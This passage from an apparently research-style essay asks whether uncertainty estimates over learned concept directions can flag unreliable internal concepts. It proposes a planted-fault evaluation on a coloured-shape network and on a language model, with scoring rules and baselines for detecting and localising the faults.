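A warning that an internal concept has become unreliable would be especially valuable if a system used that concept as a goal. Suppose developers find a direction in a medical model that tracks how well patients are doing, and build a second system that chooses the treatments with the highest scores along it. The search will favour unusual cases, including some that score highly only because the direction no longer tracks how well patients are doing. If the error bars widened in those cases, the system could use them to identify which scores not to trust.

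Standard uncertainty measures may not provide that error bar. Estimating aleatoric uncertainty requires data with correct answers, which nobody has for a concept like human values. Epistemic uncertainty, as these methods compute it, reflects whether the same training procedure could have produced a different answer. If a dozen networks all learn that patients who stop complaining are doing well, the variance between them is small. It does not include uncertainty about whether the training procedure, or the method for finding the direction, captures what the developers meant.

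Disagreement between networks can be misleading too. Suppose developers use a probe to find the "doing well" direction in each of the dozen networks. The directions might differ because the probe is unreliable, even if each network represents the patients' health accurately.

### A test with planted faults

A decisive test would be to plant faults at known places in a network and measure whether the variance can be used to locate them. The coloured-shape task would be a good starting point, because the images have known properties and the concept units can be made to match them closely. The network should have labelled concepts at several layers, some in single units and others along directions, so that a fault could be in many places.

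| Planted fault | Method | Expected variance from a weight posterior | Expected variance from GAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | Leave all large green shapes out of training, then show one | High | Possibly high |
| Unfamiliar | Show a shape far larger than any in training | Possibly high | High |
| Misrepresenting | Teach one concept unit that every small blue circle is a square | Low | Low |

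The test also needs harmless cases, such as disturbances along directions that later layers ignore, and unfamiliar images that the network handles correctly. For each case, the developer would compute the variance of each unit and the variance along each concept's direction, both with and without weighting by sensitivity. Comparing these variances with Monte Carlo estimates would show whether a missed fault is due to the propagation rules or to the source of variance.

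Detection and localisation need separate scores. Detection could be scored by the AUROC for distinguishing faulty from healthy computations, reported separately for each type of fault. The baselines should include the output's confidence, the distance of the activations from their training average, and a probe trained on labelled faults. Subhnil and colleagues required their probes to beat the best method that didn't use hidden states by 0.05, and set that margin before the evaluation. A similar rule would make it harder to present a small gain as a success.

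Localisation could be scored by how often a method ranks the place with the planted fault first. If there are 12 possible places and half of the faults are in the last one, always choosing the last place is right 50% of the time. A method that is right 40% of the time would beat random guessing, which is right about 8% of the time, but not this rule. The developer should therefore spread the faults evenly across the places or include the rule as a baseline, and should keep some places and types of fault out of any tuning.

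The developer should report results for confident errors separately, because low output confidence already reveals many other errors. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) similarly sorts cases by both confidence and correctness to distinguish features linked to uncertainty from those linked to error. It then sets the selected features to zero and measures how the model's behaviour changes. In the planted-fault test, the developer could instead restore the flagged activation to its correct value. If the flag has found the fault, this should correct the output more often than restoring a randomly chosen activation.

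The same approach could extend to language models. A developer could replace the activation for "Rome" in one sentence, at a known layer and token, with the activation for "Paris" from another. The inserted activation and its variance would both be ordinary values, so a flag could detect the fault only if the variance rose when later layers combined "Paris" with the rest of the sentence.
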